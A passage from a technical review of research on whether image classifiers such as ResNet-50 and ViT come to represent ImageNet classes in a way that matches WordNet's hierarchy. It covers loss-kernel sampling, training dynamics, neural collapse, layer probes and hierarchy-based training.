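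At low γ, where the weights can move far, neighbours often had similar colours. Colour also affected which images were least similar at γ = 100, where blue images were especially likely to have low correlations with orange ones. As γ rose, lift for colour fell and lift for WordNet concepts rose sharply. Among animals, classes close together in WordNet also became more correlated relative to distant ones. At γ = 1,300, the colour patterns were much weaker.

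The result wasn't sensitive to the exact value of γ once it was high enough. Kernels for different values became very similar between about 900 and 1,500, as measured by centred kernel alignment. The main map used a γ of 4,000.

Some of the change may come from sampling error. In this experiment, the pull towards the trained weights removed only 0.5% of a displacement per step at γ = 100, compared with 6.5% at γ = 1,300. Successive draws were therefore more alike at γ = 100, and the same number of draws contained less information. Adam and colleagues also found that the estimates settled faster at higher γ. Noise could lower the lift for WordNet, but it wouldn't by itself make neighbours share a colour, so the shift from colour to taxonomy is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

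### What tight sampling measures

Kreer and colleagues show what the covariance becomes when the perturbations are small. To a first approximation it is

g · (H + γI)⁻¹ g′

where g and g′ are the gradients of the two images' losses and H describes how steeply the total loss curves in each direction. When γ is much larger than the curvature, H hardly matters and the expression reduces to (g · g′)/γ. The correlation R is then just the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Computing it needs one gradient per image and no sampling. At very high γ, then, the loss kernel no longer contains information about the region of low loss that motivated it.

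It isn't clear whether any setting keeps the loss low while still letting it meaningfully influence the sampling. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined the same type of sampler in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. At a standard setting of γ = 100, the weights moved by about three times their typical size, and none of the 48 chains ended in the region where the model's predictions stayed roughly the same. Keeping the chains there required a γ of about 700,000, at which the loss had a negligible effect and the sampler only added Gaussian noise.

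Pythia-1B is a very different network, so these values don't apply to Inception-v1, but its perturbations don't appear to have been small either. In another experiment with γ = 4,000 and nβ = 20, the loss on an ordinary image had an average variance of 1.11, or a standard deviation of about 1.05. A change of that size in the loss multiplies or divides the probability of the correct class by nearly three.

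Random noise alone can also produce meaningful groups. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a related covariance method to group words and symbols by how a small language model, Pythia-14M, predicts them. The method found 510 clusters with the usual settings and 288 when the loss was removed from the sampling. The two sets of measurements had only a low to moderate correlation, so the loss did affect the results. Running the same control (nβ = 0) on Inception-v1 would show how much of the agreement with WordNet depends on staying in a region of low loss.

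### WordNet as a test of the method

Adam and colleagues use agreement with WordNet as evidence that the loss kernel works. That evidence is weaker if the same agreement guided the choice of γ. For example, a researcher who prefers γ = 1,300 to γ = 100 because it gives more taxonomic neighbours can't then count those neighbours as independent support for the method. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had a similar problem when they chose processing steps that raised their correlations with WordNet.

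The colour-based kernel may still correctly describe how losses vary together under large perturbations. The two settings measure different things, and comparing them with WordNet can't establish which is the right thing to measure. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way yet to choose β and γ, and suggest varying them deliberately to study a network at coarser and finer resolution.

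Still, tighter sampling has advantages that don't depend on WordNet. It stays closer to the network under study, and its estimates settle faster. Results were similar across a range of γ, so the agreement is unlikely to depend on one particular value. The untrained network had no visible groups, so tight sampling alone doesn't seem to produce a taxonomy.

The best checks are those where researchers know the right answer independently of WordNet. In one, Adam and colleagues trained Inception-v1 on data that included 1,000 mislabelled images. These images formed a separate cluster on the map, and their losses varied about twice as much as those of ordinary images. Ranking images by this variance placed a mislabelled image above an ordinary one about 96% of the time. The kernel therefore reflects how the network processes an image as well as what the image shows.

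Kreer and colleagues also checked the loss covariances by retraining. They trained 100 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested whether the covariances predicted how each subset would change the loss on test images. The covariances did about as well as the best existing method and consistently better than gradient similarity, which suggests they can contain more information than the gradients alone, at least with that experiment's settings. The scores were also stable for values of γ from 1,000 to 100,000, as long as the sampling had settled.

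The same check went less well on a language model, Pythia-14M, which Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The covariances scored 0.11 even after a wide search for good settings, while gradient similarity scored 0.20. They attribute the gap to sampling difficulties.

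## How the agreement changes during training

A network's agreement with WordNet rises steeply in the first few epochs, while the network still mislabels many pictures. It then levels off or falls a little, even as accuracy keeps improving. AlexNet showed part of this pattern. It had formed coarse groups after one epoch, but finer ones only after about 40. Studies of newer networks follow training for longer and help explain the rise and the fall.

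### True superclasses and random ones

Any network picks the right superclass more often than the right class, because a wrong class can still belong to the right superclass. Malashin and colleagues compared WordNet's superclasses with random groups of the same sizes to find out whether WordNet's have an advantage beyond that.

They trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50, MobileNet-V3 and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. After each epoch, they looked up the superclass of the network's top prediction for every validation picture. WordNet supplied three superclasses: artifacts (522 classes), animals (398) and others (80). For the control, they randomly assigned the classes to three groups of the same sizes. They used neither grouping in training, so all three scores in each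 row below come from the same predictions.

| Network | Right class | Right WordNet superclass | Right random superclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 97.7% | 87.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.6% | 97.1% | 86.3% |
| MobileNet-V3 | 75.6% | 97.2% | 86.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 96.3% | 83.0% |

The scores for random superclasses follow almost entirely from class accuracy. If a network picks the right class with probability p and its mistakes have nothing to do with the grouping, its expected score is

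p + (1 − p) × (0.522² + 0.398² + 0.08²) = p + 0.44 × (1 − p)

For ResNet-50 this gives 88%, close to the measured 87.6%. With WordNet's superclasses, 89% of ResNet-50's wrong guesses land in the right group, compared with 41% with the random superclasses. That is lower than the 98% that Alsallakh and colleagues found for natural objects and artifacts, perhaps partly because the third group here is a mixture that includes landforms and people.

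The difference in speed is larger. ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy in 6 epochs on the WordNet superclasses, but took 64 epochs on the random superclasses. The two best accuracies differ, but the comparison is fair because the 95% mark is about 90% of the total gain over guessing in both cases.

Separating animals from artifacts can't explain the whole effect. Malashin and colleagues repeated the test on animal pictures alone, with finer and finer groups. The table shows how many epochs ResNet-50 needed to reach 95% of its best accuracy.

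| Number of animal groups | WordNet groups | Random groups | How much longer random groups took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 | 7.7 times |
| 3 | 12 | 96 | 8.0 times |
| 4 | 13 | 105 | 8.1 times |
| 7 | 20 | 109 | 5.5 times |
| 8 | 25 | 114 | 4.6 times |
| 18 | 48 | 114 | 2.4 times |

The 18 groups contain about 22 classes each and include reptiles and terriers. ResNet-50 learned them much faster than random groups but more slowly than the broad ones, which is good evidence that nested groups form from the top of the hierarchy downwards. Malashin and colleagues merged some branches by hand to keep the groups similar in size, but the merging doesn't seem to affect the result much. When they used one unmodified level of WordNet, with 72 groups of very uneven size, ResNet-50 took 31 epochs to learn the true groups and 114 to learn the random ones.

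However, superclass accuracy kept rising slowly until the end of training, so networks don't finish learning the broad distinctions early. Superclass accuracy also depends on the size of the network. ResNet-18 makes 44% more class errors than ResNet-50 and 61% more superclass errors.

When Malashin and colleagues blurred the pictures, they found that networks depended on the blurred content no more at the start of training than at the end, for either classes or superclasses. This does not support one possible explanation for the early start, that networks learn coarse visual patterns first and a blurred outline is enough to recognise an animal.

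### How much classes overlap

Superclass accuracy covers only a network's final guesses and depends on where the researcher draws the groups. Malashin and colleagues therefore also followed a correlation over pairs of classes, at several layers of ResNet-50. They measured how much the pictures of two classes overlap in a layer, in four steps:

1. Take two separate sets of pictures from every class.
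2. For each beagle picture in the first set, find the distance d to the nearest corgi picture in the second set.
3. Turn d into a score of 1 − d/R, or 0 if d is greater than a chosen maximum R.
4. Average the scores to get the overlap of beagle with corgi, and subtract the result from 1 to get a distance.

Suppose R is 4 and three beagle pictures have their nearest corgi pictures at distances of 1, 2 and 5. The scores are then 0.75, 0.5 and 0. Their average, 0.42, is the overlap, so the distance between the two classes is 0.58.

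As a network learns, the gap between each class's overlap with itself and its overlap with other classes should grow. Plain Euclidean distances between activations showed no such trend. Malashin and colleagues attribute this to changes in how densely the pictures are packed, since a fixed radius takes in more pictures in a crowded region than in a sparse one. They therefore first embedded the activations in ten dimensions with UMAP, the method also used for the loss kernel's map. UMAP adjusts distances for the crowding around each point. After this step, the gap grew during training as expected.

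The correlation between these overlap distances and WordNet's path lengths rose rapidly in the first five epochs. It peaked at about 0.6 in the top layers midway through training, then began to fall. The correlation was lower in the lower layers throughout.

UMAP preserves close neighbours better than long distances, and most pairs of classes are far apart, so the embedding could explain part of the later fall in agreement. It is unlikely to explain the steep rise, because the superclass accuracies also rise steeply.

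### Class templates and mistakes over 400 epochs

Filus and Żarski found a similar rise and fall in the final layer's weights, without using UMAP. They trained six networks for 400 epochs on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 are standard convolutional networks, ViT-B and SwinV2-T are transformers, and ConvNeXt-T and MaxViT-T combine ideas from both. During training, they compared the networks' class templates and confusion matrices with WordNet's path similarity.

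They divide the development into three phases:

- **Surge.** Over roughly the first 25 epochs, templates of related classes move together and agreement with WordNet climbs. The similarity between each class and its closest 5% of classes peaks after about 15 epochs in convolutional networks and 40 in transformers.
- **Refinement.** Templates of similar classes move apart again, and agreement drops slightly.
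- **Stabilisation.** The similarities settle down, while the networks go on removing mistakes.

Convolutional networks went through the surge faster than transformers. After five epochs, ResNet-18's template matrix had clear blocks, while SwinV2-T's were barely visible. By epoch 25, both had clear blocks. The transformers ended with higher agreement, but architecture may not be the only reason. Only the transformers' training is described as including CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another and splits the label between the two classes. Training on these split labels could separate related classes less strongly.

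Another reason for caution is that a single unusually dissimilar pair of classes can shift the score, because rescaling each matrix before taking the uncentred cosine subtracts its lowest value. The early surge in agreement is better supported than the ranking of architectures, because it also appeared with three other ways of comparing the matrices and on CIFAR-100. Some bumps in the curves coincided with changes in the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

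During training, the networks' wrong guesses also moved closer to the true class in WordNet, then slightly further away. Filus and Żarski ranked all classes by their WordNet similarity to the true class and scored each wrong guess by its position in the list, from 1 at the top to 0 at the bottom. Random guesses would average about 0.5. The networks' score peaked and then declined to about 0.75, which puts the typical wrong guess about a quarter of the way down the list.

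The decline is probably due to which pictures remain difficult. At epoch 5, MobileNetV2 mistook a missile for a Dalmatian. By epoch 50, its errors included classifying parallel bars as a horizontal bar and a golden retriever as a saluki. At epoch 299, it classified a retriever in a plastic box as a dome and a blurred retriever as an electric guitar. Once a network has learned to separate similar breeds, the pictures it still gets wrong are odd, blurred or mislabelled. Its predictions for those can be far from the labels in WordNet even if its representation of the classes hasn't changed.

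That explanation doesn't account for the fall in template agreement, because templates don't depend on which pictures the network gets wrong. Filus and Żarski suggest two causes: the network may learn relations that WordNet's hierarchy leaves out, such as which objects appear together, or it may separate similar classes that it would otherwise confuse.

### Why broad distinctions come first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) accounts for the order of learning with a mathematical model. The model is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn and has no non-linear step such as a ReLU. Its input names an item, such as a canary, and its output lists the item's properties, such as "can fly".

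The method splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Each mode links a contrast between items, such as animals against plants, to the properties that go with it, such as moving or having roots. The mode's strength, s, measures how much of the data it accounts for. If a is how much of a mode the network has learned so far, then

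da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

where τ depends on the learning rate. When a is close to 0, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, so strong modes take off first. If a starts at a small value ε, the time it takes to come within ε of s is approximately

t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

A linear network with only one weight matrix learns all its modes at about the same time, so the ordering depends on having more than one layer.

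The eight-class tree shows why broad distinctions are the strong ones. Give each class one property for every link above it, so that a corgi has the properties "animal", "dog" and "corgi". The similarity of two classes is the number of properties they share: 3 for a class with itself, 2 for corgi and beagle, 1 for corgi and robin, and 0 for corgi and truck. Saxe and colleagues show that s² for a distinction is one member's total similarity to its own group minus its total similarity to the neighbouring group. With τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the results are:

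| Distinction | s² | s | Time to learn | Share learned at time 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals from artifacts | (3 + 2 + 1 + 1) − 0 = 7 | 2.65 | 2.1 | 91% |
| Dogs from birds | (3 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 3 | 1.73 | 3.0 | 51% |
| Corgis from beagles | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1.00 | 4.6 | 17% |

Broad distinctions are stronger because more classes contribute to each total. For the same reason, a group with many classes should stand out early in training, and this may be true of ImageNet's 120 dog breeds.

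The model also reproduces the surge and refinement. In the layer between the two weight matrices, the cosine similarity of corgi and beagle starts at 0, rises to about 0.8 by time 1.5 and ends at 0.37. The network learns what the two breeds have in common before it learns what separates them. But the correlation between pairwise class similarities and the tree's path lengths stays above 0.95. The model therefore explains why similar classes move together and then apart, but it does not explain a substantial fall in agreement.

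A network doesn't always learn broad distinctions first. If dogs and birds had opposite properties, so that corgi and robin had a similarity of −1 instead of 1, s² would be 7 for the distinction between dogs and birds and 3 for the distinction between animals and artifacts. The network would then learn the middle level before the top one. Saxe and colleagues suggest that this could explain why people often learn a middle-level category such as "bird" before a broader or narrower one.

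An image classifier has rich inputs and flat labels as outputs, the reverse of the model's arrangement. The same reasoning should still roughly apply at the start of training. While the weights are small, the equations depend almost entirely on the correlations between inputs and outputs. In these correlations, the modes for broad distinctions are strong if pictures of related classes resemble one another. Real classifiers are also non-linear, but Saxe and colleagues point to an earlier simulation in which a non-linear network separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items.

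### Neural collapse

The loss function plausibly explains why agreement falls later in training. Once a network gives "truck" almost no probability for a corgi picture, moving the two classes further apart barely reduces the loss. Most of the remaining loss comes from classes such as "beagle", so training increasingly separates classes that WordNet groups together.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described where this process leads. They kept training networks that already classified almost all their training pictures correctly. In the layer before the class scores, the representations of each class's pictures moved towards their mean. The class means, centred on the average over all classes, approached equal lengths and equal angles to each other. The class templates came to point in the same directions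 as these centred means.

The final angle follows from a short calculation. Let u₁ to u_C be the centred class means of C classes, scaled to length 1, and let c be the cosine between any two of them. Centred means of equal length add up to zero, so

0 = ‖u₁ + … + u_C‖² = C + C(C − 1)c

and therefore c = −1/(C − 1). This is −0.14 for eight classes and −0.001 for 1,000. Every pair has the same cosine, so corgi is exactly as close to beagle as to truck. A Pearson or Spearman correlation with WordNet is then undefined, because one of the two matrices has no variation.

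The correlation with WordNet is harder to interpret when a network is close to collapse, because it doesn't depend on the size of the differences between pairs. If those differences shrank to a hundredth of their original size but kept the same pattern, the correlation would stay exactly the same. It falls only if the hierarchical part of the differences shrinks more than the rest. A steady or slightly lower correlation therefore doesn't show whether the groups are still well separated or have nearly vanished.

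Another problem with centred kernel alignment is that it includes each class's similarity to itself. A fully collapsed network would therefore score 0.76 on the eight-class tree, even though its representations have no hierarchy.

### How close ordinary training comes

Papyan and colleagues saw networks move towards collapse on all seven datasets they tried, including ImageNet. But their ImageNet training was unusual because they used only 600 pictures per class and skipped augmentation, the standard practice of randomly cropping, flipping or recolouring training pictures. This let the networks fit nearly all their training data but made them less accurate on new pictures. Their ResNet-152 labelled 64% of test pictures correctly, compared with 79% for the smaller ResNet-50 that Malashin and colleagues trained with augmentation.

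Malashin and colleagues repeated the procedure with a ResNet-152 and found only moderate convergence towards collapse. At the end of training, a UMAP map of individual training images showed no hierarchy, but a map of the class means still showed a faded one. They think averaging removes noise that hides the hierarchy in single images. Adding only random horizontal flips stopped the network from fitting all its training data, and the collapse did not appear.

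Perfect collapse also has requirements that some classifiers can't meet. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), the number of classes can be at most one more than the number of features in the last hidden layer, the classes must have equal numbers of examples, and the labels must be free of noise. ResNet-18 has 512 features in that layer, so it can't place 1,000 class means at equal angles. ResNet-50 has 2,048, which is enough.

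It is also unclear how far collapse extends beyond the training pictures. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites one study that found it only on training data and another that found it on test pictures and even new classes. Malashin and colleagues did not see it on validation pictures, which most comparisons with WordNet use. Full collapse therefore does not describe ordinary ImageNet classifiers well, and the fall in agreement in ResNet-50 is at most a partial effect of the pressure toward collapse.

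### Structure that survives collapse

Networks that seem to have collapsed can still retain information about how images resemble each other. Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by changing the labels so that they no longer matched the images' natural groups.

One experiment randomly split the pictures in each of the ten classes between two labels, giving 20 labels in total, so "cat" became two labels. Early in training, ResNet-18 grouped the pictures into the ten original classes. It later separated the 20 labels, but at the end of training the two halves of each class were still closer to each other than to other classes. Each original class is comparable to a WordNet superclass containing two labels. This is an extreme case, however, because no visible feature separates the two halves, so the network can only memorise which picture has which label.

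In the opposite experiment, Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes into five labels, combining, for example, airplanes with dogs. The network's representations formed five tight clusters, as neural collapse predicts. But each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes and remained after 1,000 epochs. By clustering the activations and training a new final layer on the resulting clusters, they recovered the ten classes with over 93% accuracy on test pictures, about the same as with ordinary training on all ten labels.

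The surviving structure depended on how similar the pictures were. Trained with CIFAR-100's 20 official superclasses as labels, ResNet-18 mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept both apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters, while the three other invertebrates in their superclass were more distinct. When Yang and colleagues instead grouped the classes into 20 superclasses at random, the classes within each superclass were much easier to separate.

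On the five merged labels, Yang and colleagues found this structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the training settings. The experiments used small images and few classes, and none measured agreement with WordNet. They make it plausible that a hierarchy can survive partial collapse in an ImageNet classifier, but they don't show how much of it would survive.

### Lower and upper layers

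Researchers disagree about which layers of a network represent the broad groups of classes. Huang and colleagues saw broad groups in AlexNet's lower layers and finer groups only in higher ones. Lower layers also tend to settle earlier in training, so networks may learn the broad groups first because the lower layers are enough to recognise them.

Malashin and colleagues tested this idea with linear probes, simple classifiers that use only the activations of one layer. They trained each probe to recognise the 1,000 classes from ten pictures per class, then scored its guesses on the three WordNet superclasses. In ResNet-18, superclass accuracy rose from 73% after the first block of layers to 80%, 88% and 96% after the next three. Always guessing "artifact" would score about 52%. In every network they tested, probes on upper layers were more accurate for both classes and superclasses, so they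 conclude that the first layers don't contain enough information to recognise superclasses well.

The two findings are compatible. An accuracy of 73% after the first block means that lower layers contain some coarse structure, as Huang and colleagues found. The probe results contradict only the stronger claim that lower layers are sufficient. The probes may underestimate the structure in those layers, since they can use only information that a weighted sum can extract. Probes trained on the full training set did better than those trained on ten pictures per class, but the layers ranked in the same order.

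The way researchers represent a class also affects where the hierarchy seems to appear. Malashin and colleagues compared WordNet's path lengths with three kinds of distance in ResNet-50, all after a UMAP embedding:

| Part of ResNet-50 | Between single pictures | Between class means | From class overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Block 2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Block 3 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
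| Last hidden layer | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Class scores | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Agreement reaches its maximum by the third block when measured with class means, which Huang and colleagues also used, but when measured with individual pictures it is almost absent in the first block and rises through the last. Averaging removes differences in pose and lighting, which probably hide much of what related classes have in common in lower layers. A study that uses class means will therefore find the hierarchy at lower layers than one that compares individual pictures.

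## Whether pictures, labels or training method produce the agreement

A classifier's agreement with WordNet could come from the pictures, because related things tend to look alike. It could also depend on the labels or on what the training method rewards. To separate these influences, researchers have compared pictures without a network, studied networks that learned without labels, and trained networks to follow a hierarchy.

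### Simple picture features

Categories that are further apart in WordNet tend to look more different, even when pictures are compared using a very simple measure. Deselaers and Ferrari (2011) showed this in *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, using an early version of ImageNet with 9.4 million pictures in 14,791 categories. They described each picture with GIST, a fixed method that involves no learning. GIST divides the picture into a 4 × 4 grid and records how strong the edges in each cell are at several orientations and scales, which gives 960 numbers per picture.

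The WordNet distance between two categories was their Jiang-Conrath distance, with probabilities based on how many ImageNet pictures fall under each concept. The visual distance was the average distance from one category's mean GIST description to every picture in the other category. When the pairs of categories were sorted into 100 bins by WordNet distance, the average visual distance rose steadily with WordNet distance. Colour histograms, which ignore shape, and counts of small local patterns gave similar curves.

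Backgrounds account for part of the agreement. Deselaers and Ferrari repeated the GIST measurement on the objects alone, using the bounding boxes ImageNet had for 548 of the categories. Visual distance then rose quickly among close relatives and levelled off, so that all distant categories looked about equally different. With whole pictures, it rose more slowly at first and sped up again at the largest semantic distances. They suggest that dogs and horses look more alike because they often appear in similar places, while animals and manufactured objects appear in very different ones. If so, much of the split between animals and artifacts in these simple features comes from the surroundings. Trained networks' guesses about pictures with the object removed showed that they use backgrounds too.

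The same study supports the idea that agreement is weaker among artifacts because WordNet often groups them by function. Deselaers and Ferrari looked for the single picture that best represents each category. This approach worked best for natural categories such as "rift valley" and "Atlantic manta", and worst for artifacts defined by their function, such as "grate".

The main result, though, is a curve of averages rather than a correlation. The 14,791 categories form more than 100 million pairs, about a million per bin. An average over that many pairs can rise smoothly even if WordNet distance is a poor guide to how different any two categories look.

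### Five visual measures and five WordNet measures

Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, calculated a correlation for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. To avoid relying on one definition of similarity, they averaged five measures of each kind:

- **WordNet:** path length, a similar measure that takes the hierarchy's maximum depth into account, two measures based on shared ancestors, and Jiang-Conrath distance.
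- **Pictures:** two measures of pixel-by-pixel difference, an index designed to reflect how people see image distortions, GIST distance, and how often five trained ResNet-32 networks confused the two classes.

The average rank correlation was 0.89 among the WordNet measures but only 0.17 among the visual measures. The choice of WordNet formula therefore matters much less here than the choice of visual measure.

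Brust and Denzler found a rank correlation of 0.23 between the averaged visual similarity and the averaged WordNet similarity. It disappeared when they shuffled the class names. A baseline that gives each class a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with every other class reached 0.17, so they call the link between visual and semantic similarity real but weak.

The baseline makes the link look weaker than it is. It can only score above zero because the matrices include the diagonal, which is 1% of a 100 × 100 matrix. Any measure that ranks those entries highest, and has few ties, will have a rank correlation with the baseline of

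√(3 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.17

regardless of how it ranks the other 9,900 entries. The diagonal adds only about 0.03 to the correlation of 0.23, so the correlation over pairs of different classes should still be about 0.2.

One of the five visual measures uses the confusions of trained networks, which alone had a correlation of 0.39 with WordNet. Without that measure, the overall figure would probably be slightly lower. Simple features of the pictures therefore have a correlation of very roughly 0.2 with WordNet before any network is trained. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 for AlexNet's first layer, although they used different pictures and a different WordNet measure. The later layers of trained networks typically have correlations of 0.4 to 0.6.

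The three worst mismatches shown in Brust and Denzler's paper all pair "forest" with an animal. The pictures look alike because the animals stand among trees, but the concepts are far apart in WordNet.

A pixel comparison misses similarities that a network can learn to detect, such as the paws and muzzle that two dogs in different poses share. So although the correlation is only 0.2, the rest of the agreement could still come from the pictures rather than the labels.

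### Networks trained without labels

Filus and colleagues compared networks trained with and without labels using a measure they call Similarity Depth. It tests whether the classes that a network represents as most alike are also close in WordNet:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of classes.
2. Link the most similar pair, then the next most similar, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the classes are connected.
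3. Look up the depth of the least common ancestor for each link.
4. Average these depths.

The invented eight-class network from earlier shows how to read the result. Its tree has seven links. Four join the two members of a group, such as corgi and beagle, whose shared ancestor is at depth 3, counting the top as depth 1. One joins dogs to birds at depth 2, and two join animals to artifacts at depth 1. The average depth is 16/7, or 2.29. Links based on the WordNet tree itself would average 17/7, or 2.43, and random links 11/7, or 1.57. The network's average is therefore five sixths of the way from chance to a perfect match.

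Filus and colleagues used the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet. They also tried splitting the classes into clusters before linking them, but the values here are for all 100 classes together.

| Source of the links | Training | Similarity Depth |
|---|---|---|
| MaxViT | Labels | 7.08 |
| DenseNet-121 | Labels | 7.13 |
| ResNet-152 | Labels | 7.29 |
| ConvNeXt | Labels | 7.33 |
| MobileNetV2 | Labels | 7.34 |
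| Swin | Labels | 7.58 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Labels | 7.62 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 7.64 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures only | 7.68 |
| CLIP | Pictures with text | 7.82 |
| WordNet path similarity | None | 8.52 |

DINOv2 learned without class labels, yet its measured agreement with WordNet is as high as that of the networks trained with them, so labels don't seem to be necessary. Olson and colleagues found features for whales and woodwind instruments in DINOv2, which also suggests this.

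The ranking of the networks is much less informative. Filus and colleagues measured DINOv2 and CLIP by their image features, but measured the eight supervised networks by their class templates, which have to separate similar classes. Those eight also learned from only 50,000 pictures, far fewer than DINOv2 and CLIP. Either difference could explain why DINOv2 ranks slightly ahead.

Filus and colleagues don't report a value for random links, so it is unclear how far each score exceeds chance. Even an animal and an artifact share the concept "whole" at depth 4, so the scale doesn't start at zero. If random links averaged 5, DINOv2 would cover 76% of the range between that average and WordNet's own value, and if they averaged 6, it would cover 67%. An average above 7 is unlikely, because about 42% of pairs in the full set of 1,000 classes join an animal to an artifact. To bring the average up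 to 7, the other pairs would have to share ancestors at an average depth of about 9, the level of "vertebrate".

Filus and colleagues take average depths between 7 and 8 as evidence that networks represent specific categories, but links of very different depths can produce such an average. Two hunting dogs share an ancestor at depth 15, so one such link and four links at depth 5 average 7. Some individual links, such as the one between coral reef and mushroom, make little sense in WordNet.

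Labels still affect the agreement even if they aren't necessary for it. When Huang and colleagues trained AlexNet on only two broad groups, the finer groups almost vanished from its last layer. CLIP's high value may also come partly from the captions it was trained on, since people use words like "dog" and "animal" in them.

### Training a network to match WordNet

Teaching a network WordNet's hierarchy explicitly would add nothing if ordinary training already captured it fully. To test this, Barz and Denzler (2018), in *Hierarchy-based Image Embeddings for Semantic Image Retrieval*, gave each class a fixed target point based on WordNet and trained a network to map pictures to those points.

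They define the similarity of two classes as 1 minus the height of their least common ancestor, divided by the height of the whole tree. In a tree of height 3, dog and cat meet at "mammal", at height 1, so their similarity is 2/3. Both meet trout at "animal", at height 2, so their similarity to trout is 1/3. The method then places the classes one at a time, so that every point has length 1 and the product of any two points equals the similarity of their classes:

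- dog = (1, 0, 0)
- cat = (0.67, 0.75, 0)
- trout = (0.33, 0.15, 0.93)

The method needs one dimension for each class. It also requires the hierarchy to be a tree, but a class in WordNet can have more than one parent. A golf cart, for example, is both a vehicle and a piece of golf equipment, so it is close to cars and to golf balls, which are far from each other. It may be impossible to place points at such distances from each other, so Barz and Denzler cut WordNet down to a tree for training.

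They tested the networks by image search. For each test picture, they retrieved the 250 most similar pictures in order of similarity. For the first result, the first two, and so on up to all 250, they added up how close the results' classes were to the right class in WordNet and divided by the highest possible total. The score is the average of these fractions. Only 50 of the pictures searched belong to each ImageNet class, so a high score also requires results from related classes. The table shows the scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

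| Training | Search score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | 0.71 | 73.9% |
| Matching the WordNet points | 0.79 | 49.0% |
| Both | 0.82 | 69.2% |

Training explicitly on the hierarchy raises the score from 0.71 to 0.82, so ordinary training leaves out a good deal of the hierarchy. It is harder to judge how much ordinary training captures, because random results would also score above zero and Barz and Denzler don't report that baseline.

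The gain came with lower accuracy, and the drop was severe when the WordNet points were the only target. One likely reason is that closely related classes have nearly the same target. In a tree 15 levels high, two classes directly under one parent would have a target similarity of 14/15, or 0.93, so a small error could make the network confuse them. Flat labels reward a network for separating such classes, so the two kinds of training conflict most at the finest level.

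Accuracy fell much less on CIFAR-100. With both kinds of training, a ResNet-110 lost less than half a percentage point, while its search score rose from 0.75 to 0.83. When Barz and Denzler trained a network from scratch on about 24,000 pictures of 555 bird species, using a hierarchy supplied with the pictures, accuracy rose from 33% to 59%. Information about which species are related seems to help most when there are few pictures.

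These networks were tested on new pictures of the classes they had trained on. The higher scores show that a network can learn a hierarchy it is given, but not that it can place an unfamiliar class correctly. Barz and Denzler say that new classes remain a problem.

### Representations designed for hierarchies

Another approach gives a network a representation that suits hierarchies in general, without specifying which hierarchy to learn. *Are "Hierarchical" Visual Representations Hierarchical?* (Shen, Farhadi and Kusupati, 2023) compares two such designs with their standard counterparts.

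One was MERU, a version of CLIP that places pictures in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. The other was a ResNet-50 with Matryoshka representations, which are trained so that the first few numbers are useful by themselves, as are progressively longer stretches from the start. The short versions are meant to hold broad information, with the longer ones adding detail.

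Shen and colleagues built 12 small sets of ImageNet classes, each with 10 or 17 superclasses and two classes per superclass. The superclass "pot", for example, contained the classes coffeepot and teapot. They clustered the networks' representations and checked how well the clusters matched the classes and superclasses.

MERU and CLIP were almost indistinguishable on all 12 sets. The Matryoshka network separated individual classes better than the standard ResNet-50 once it used more than 64 numbers per picture, but on most sets it was no better at finding superclasses. It did better at both levels on the four sets whose classes were all closely related, such as different mammals or different items of clothing. Shen and colleagues conclude that neither MERU nor the Matryoshka network captures hierarchy better in general.

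The test covers only two levels at a time, so it can't rule out an advantage in a deeper tree. The classes also come from BREEDS, a revised version of ImageNet's hierarchy whose groups are meant to make both visual and semantic sense. That probably makes the groups easier for every network to learn and the differences between networks smaller. Even so, using a representation that can hold a hierarchy apparently doesn't make a network learn WordNet's. Barz and Denzler got a clear improvement by supplying the hierarchy itself.

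### Human judgements as the standard

WordNet is partly a substitute for human judgement, which is much more expensive to collect. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, compared networks with people directly. They showed 473 people sets of three ImageNet pictures and asked which was the odd one out. The sets were of three kinds:

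- **Coarse:** three pictures from three different categories.
- **Class boundary:** two pictures from one class and one from another.
- **Fine:** three pictures from the same class.

The researchers sampled pictures from 717 broader groups instead of the 1,000 classes to keep dogs and birds from dominating. In each set of three pictures, they found the two whose representations in the network had the largest dot product and counted the third as the network's choice of odd one out. The score is the share of sets on which the network chose the same picture as most people.

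Only the coarse sets properly test agreement with a hierarchy. Class-boundary sets mainly test whether a network recognises that two pictures show the same class. In fine sets, all three pictures have the same label, so WordNet provides no basis for a prediction.

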